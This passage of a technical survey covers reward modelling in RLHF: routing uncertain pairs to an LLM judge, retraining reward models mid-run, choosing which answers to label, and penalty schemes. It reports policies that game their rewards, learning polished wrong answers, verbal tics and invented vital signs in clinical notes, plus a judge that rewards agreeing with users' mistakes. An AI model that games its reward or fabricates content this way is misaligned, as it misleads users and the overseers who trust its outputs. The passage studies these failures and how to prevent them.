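The training algorithm needs an advantage for each answer, not a verdict on each pair. Xu and colleagues used RLOO, which gives answer $i$ of $K$ the advantage

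$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i}(r_i - r_j).$$

The right-hand side contains only differences, which both the reward model and the judge provide. A win in DeepSeek-R1's verdict counts as a difference of 2, a loss as −2 and a tie as 0. Suppose the reward model puts the first of four answers 0.6 ahead of the second, 0.3 behind the third and 0.5 behind the fourth. The first answer's advantage is then $-0.2/3$, or about −0.07. If the last pair is unfamiliar to the reward model and the judge prefers the first answer, the −0.5 becomes 2 and the advantage rises to about 0.77, so training makes that answer more likely instead of less likely.

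### How much routing helps

Xu and colleagues compared this routing with sending the judge the same number of randomly chosen pairs. They used RM-Bench, which contains 11,943 pairs in which the better answer is known.

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Time, uncertain pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s |
| 2% | 68.7% | 68.5% | 632 s |
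| 11% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s |
| 27% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 2,200 s |
| 44% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s |

Sending 44% of pairs to the judge closed 45% of the gap between the reward model and the judge when the pairs were chosen at random, and 69% when they were chosen by uncertainty. The uncertain pairs also took the judge longer, presumably because they were harder, so judging 44% of the pairs took 53% of the time needed to judge them all.

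On RewardBench, an easier test, routing all pairs to the judge instead of none raised accuracy from 87.3% to 92.3% and the time from 107 to 1,113 seconds. Routing the most uncertain 24% of pairs gave 90.6% accuracy in 540 seconds. Routing a random 42.5% of pairs took the same time and gave 89.1%.

The reward model sometimes gives a wrong verdict with high confidence, and routing can't correct those errors. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is the more polished one, the reward model alone was right 44.9% of the time. Routing 44% of all pairs to the judge raised this to 65.3%, still well below the judge's 78.9%. A policy that learns to write polished wrong answers could therefore keep earning rewards for many that never reach the judge.

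The gains were much smaller after training. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 19,500 prompts with four answers each, and language models graded the results.

| Pairs sent to the judge during training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| (Starting policy) | 24.5% | 22.3% |
| None | 28.1% | 25.4% |
| 6.6%, uncertain | 28.9% | 26.3% |
| 18.3%, uncertain | 29.8% | 26.5% |
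| 6.4%, random | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| 17.5%, random | 28.5% | 26.0% |

The best Arena-Hard score is 1.7 points above the score without a judge, and each score has a margin of error of about two points. When a random 6.4% of pairs went to the judge, the score fell by 1.6 points. That drop gives a rough idea of the size of the noise, because a more accurate judge shouldn't make the policy worse. Sending uncertain pairs to the judge beat sending random pairs on both benchmarks at every threshold, so the effect is probably real but small.

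Xu and colleagues didn't train a policy on DeepSeek-R1's verdicts alone, which would have taken about 117,000 calls instead of 21,363, so we don't know how much of the judge's benefit the router kept. The reward model also learned from about 6,800 human preferences rather than the judge's labels, so it disagrees with the judge partly because people and DeepSeek-R1 prefer different answers. The results therefore don't measure how well routing corrects the errors a reward model makes when it learns to imitate a judge.

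The run was also short, at about 76 batches of prompts. In a longer run, the policy's answers would drift away from the reward model's training data, and the router would automatically send more of them to the judge. This is an advantage of the design because it detects when the reward model is out of date, but the judge's share of the work, and the bill, would grow during training. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold to limit the number of calls, though some unfamiliar pairs would then go unchecked.

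*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines quick verdicts and slower reasoning in one model. The model, a version of Qwen3-8B, first gives a verdict in a single token. It writes out its reasoning only if the probabilities of the two verdicts are close and too much probability has gone to tokens that aren't verdicts. Over three benchmarks, average accuracy was 77.6% with quick verdicts alone, 84.2% with reasoning every time and 84.3% with the combination, which used 22.5% fewer tokens than reasoning every time. The reduction was 39% on RewardBench but only 6% on JudgeBench, a harder test. A policy's answers to the same prompt are often close in quality, so the reduction during training could be closer to 6%.

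### Retraining the reward model during the run

Routing doesn't change the reward model, but a developer can also train it further on the judge's verdicts on fresh answers. This is the usual remedy when a reward model goes out of date.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four rounds of iterated RLHF on a small scale. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled them. A 70-million-parameter reward model learned from the labels, and a 410-million-parameter policy then trained against it for 6,000 steps. The large reward model was also the gold standard for measuring the policy's quality.

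The gap between the small model's scores and the gold standard narrowed from round to round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some reward hacking remained after the fourth. First-round policies that moved far from their starting point ended up with negative gold-standard scores, while fourth-round policies kept positive ones. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest labels or averaging the reward models from different rounds. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, this setup measures the small model's errors in copying the judge, not the judge's own mistakes.

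In the most reliable version, the policy went back to its original weights at the start of each round. When Wolf and colleagues kept training the latest policy instead, it exploited the second reward model too and never recovered. Its average gold-standard score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. When a reward model is retrained in the middle of a run, the policy normally continues from its current weights, so the reward model has to be updated before the policy starts exploiting it.

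Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated the reward model far more often. Working at Google DeepMind, they trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model as the policy and updated both it and the reward model after every batch of 64 prompts. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers and a labeller compared two of them. In place of people, the labeller was a separate reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. Training loops like this tend to improve the policy at first and then collapse. They prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every training signal. The resulting policy did much better than one trained against a fixed reward model with the same number of labels.

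They also tried to update the policy from the labels without a reward model, as in online preferences, but could not make this competitive. Guo and colleagues found the opposite at Google in 2024, but they kept their reward model fixed. An up-to-date reward model can get more out of each label, because it can pick the best and worst of all 16 answers when the labeller has compared only two. If a judge is cheap enough to score all 16, much of that advantage should disappear.

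Two other methods can keep the reward model current without having a judge label every round of answers. *Cooper* (2025) updates the policy and the reward model in the same loop on questions with known answers. A rule picks out a correct answer from the policy's attempts, another language model turns it into a bad one, and the reward model learns from the pair. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between training the policy against the current reward model and updating the reward model so that it can still distinguish between the new policy's answers.

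### Choosing which answers to label

When labels are scarce, it helps to use them on pairs whose outcome the reward model can't predict. Asghari and colleagues attached 100 small networks to their reward model, each estimating which answer would win. Of the 120 possible pairs among 16 answers, they sent the labeller the one on which these estimates varied most. When the task was to classify the sentiment of a comment, the method selected "positive" against "Neutral" rather than "Positive." against "Positive sentiment.", a less useful comparison because both answers mean the same thing.

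With this selection, fewer than 20,000 labels produced as good a policy as 200,000 labels on the starting policy's answers. The tenfold reduction in labels comes from fresh answers, constant updates and selection together. The labeller also measured the win rates, so the result shows how quickly a policy can learn to satisfy that labeller. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate from a fitted curve to project a thousandfold reduction at a million labels.

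Reducing the number of labels matters less when they come from a judge than when they come from people. At the rates in *How2Everything* and Lee and colleagues' study, 180,000 labels would cost roughly $390 from GPT-5 and about $120,000 from people. Choosing carefully which examples to label is worthwhile mainly when the labeller is a person, or a judge that reasons at length about long answers.

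Selection can also make a biased judge more harmful. Suppose the judge overrates long answers, and most of the selected pairs set a long answer against a short one. The labels then can't separate people's preferences from the judge's bias. Du and colleagues combine the judge's labels with some human ones to estimate both at the same time. They select the pairs that reveal most about people's preferences after allowing for the bias, and give priority to errors that would change the policy's behavior. They tested the method with 17 judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbots' answers. Allowing for the bias reduced the average shortfall of a proxy policy relative to the best possible one by 29.1%.

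### Penalties and mixed rewards

A judge can also look for specific faults while the reward model measures overall quality. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, built such a system, called Dynalize, and tried it on clinical counseling and creative writing. Every five training steps, a large model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 of the policy's recent answers with their rewards. If it finds a bad habit that the reward model seems to favor, it writes a description of it. A smaller judge then checks every new answer for all the habits on the list, and the reward becomes

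$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda \sum_j h_j(x,y),$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $h_j$ is 1 if the answer shows habit $j$ and 0 if not. With $\lambda = 0.5$, one habit costs half a point. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that cancels the lead of an answer that people would prefer 62% of the time, and three habits cancel a lead of 82%.

Both reward models had learned from human preferences. The policy was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, trained for 200 steps of 512 answers.

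| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Average near the end |
|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counseling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Creative writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 |

In both tasks, when the policy was trained on the reward model alone, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark score peaked and then fell. That policy eventually started about 60% of its counseling replies with "Okay", and almost all its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Adding penalties prevented most of the decline and also raised the peak, so it helped more than stopping early would have. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the counseling benchmark, which is a reason for caution. However, the policy trained without penalties also peaked and then declined when Kimi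 K3 was the grader.

A penalty works only while some answers to a prompt still lack the penalized habit. If all 16 answers start with "Okay", they all lose half a point and the penalty has no effect. The system can't act before a habit appears, and it relies on GLM 5.2 to detect the habit before all the answers have it.

In Dynalize, the judge still reads all 102,400 answers, but its job is easier, so a smaller model can do it. A developer could reduce the number of judge calls by checking only the answers with above-average rewards, since those are the ones that training reinforces. A larger $\lambda$ would make the penalty too large for any reward model score to outweigh, but then one false alarm would be enough to make the policy avoid a good answer.

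Adding the judge's overall score to the reward model's is simpler, but the two scales have to match. Suppose the reward model gives three answers 2, 4 and 9, and the judge gives them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The plain sums are 2.9, 4.8 and 9.1, so the third answer ranks first even though the judge gave it by far the lowest score. If each set of scores is first standardized within the group, as in GRPO, the sums are about −0.18, 0.22 and −0.05, and the second answer ranks first. An answer then has to score reasonably well on both, which makes errors harder to exploit if the judge and the reward model make different ones. A reward model distilled from the same judge would add less protection, because it shares the judge's systematic errors.

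Baldo and colleagues also tested whether the reward model could learn to avoid the problems itself. They made about 15,000 new pairs from the policy's answers, each pairing an answer that showed a listed habit with one that didn't, and added them to the original 30,000. Retraining hardly changed the reward model's test accuracy, which went from 78.5% to 78.6%. A new policy trained against it improved and then declined as before, mostly through different habits. The new pairs probably taught the reward model only about the listed habits. The better answer in each pair also had to score well with the old reward model, so any other mistakes in the old scores carried over.

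### Labelling the answers that training will reach

The designs so far treat the expensive judge as reliable. Dandapanthula and colleagues consider how to correct a flawed judge with a few labels from a better source, such as a physician. Their method, envelope sampling, selects which answers should get those labels.

Labeling the starting policy's answers can do little to correct a judge's mistakes, as a trivia experiment by Dandapanthula and colleagues shows. The starting model saw a question, a relevant fact and a user's mistaken guess, and it repeated the mistake only 3.1% of the time. The judge had instructions to reward agreement with the user. Each question had only two possible answers, so the researchers could calculate that training against this judge would raise the error rate to 37.7%. They then replaced the judge's scores with the truth on labeled answers. After 256 labels on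 the starting model's answers, the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of those labels went to correct answers and the judge's mistakes were on the wrong ones.

Envelope sampling is a way to find the judge's mistakes on the kinds of answers that training will produce. The developer first trains a policy against the uncorrected judge to see what it ends up writing, then samples answers from that policy. Answers the policy was less likely to write have a better chance of being kept, because training against the corrected judge will produce slightly different answers. After using the trusted labels to correct the judge, the developer starts the real training run from the original policy.

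In the trivia experiment, 256 labels chosen this way reduced the error rate to 2.1%. Labeling both answers to all 58 questions took about 450 draws, compared with more than 14,000 from the starting model. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that their sampling rule gives the smallest possible worst-case coverage factor if the true reward and the corrected judge both stay within a set distance of the original judge, a condition that developers usually can't check.

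They also trained Qwen3-4B to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge, Qwen3-8B, scored each note's completeness, so it rewarded notes with invented vital signs. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the judge's rubric after seeing just eight notes with trusted scores. GPT-5.6 Terra supplied those scores in place of physicians and also graded the final notes. The table shows the results after 64 training updates.

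| Source of the eight labelled notes | Quality, from 0 to 1 | Notes with severe fabrications |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.589 | 29 of 192 |
| Policy trained against the uncorrected judge | 0.680 | 1 of 192 |
| Envelope sampling | 0.666 | 4 of 192 |

After 128 updates, 19.8% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs when the labels came from the starting policy, compared with 1.0% with envelope sampling and 1.6% for the untrained model. But quality with envelope sampling was 0.658, hardly better than the untrained model's 0.651, so the method mainly kept training from making the notes worse.

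In the middle row of the table, plain samples from the policy trained against the uncorrected judge did at least as well as envelope sampling. Across three runs, the two methods had 17 of 24 picked notes in common. The special weighting did help in the trivia experiment, where plain samples left an error rate of 4.8% after 256 labels. A developer could reasonably start with plain samples because they are simpler to collect.

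The same approach could repair a distilled reward model, with the judge supplying the trusted labels. The developer would train a trial policy against the reward model, have the judge label the policy's outputs, and retrain the reward model on those labels before the main run. The theory covers this case, but the experiments did not test it. Baldo and colleagues tried a similar retraining and it failed, although their new labels covered only habits they had already found. Judge labels for overall quality might correct more of the reward model's errors. Even so, the policy in their second run learned new habits that exploited the reward model, so one round of retraining may not be enough for a long run.
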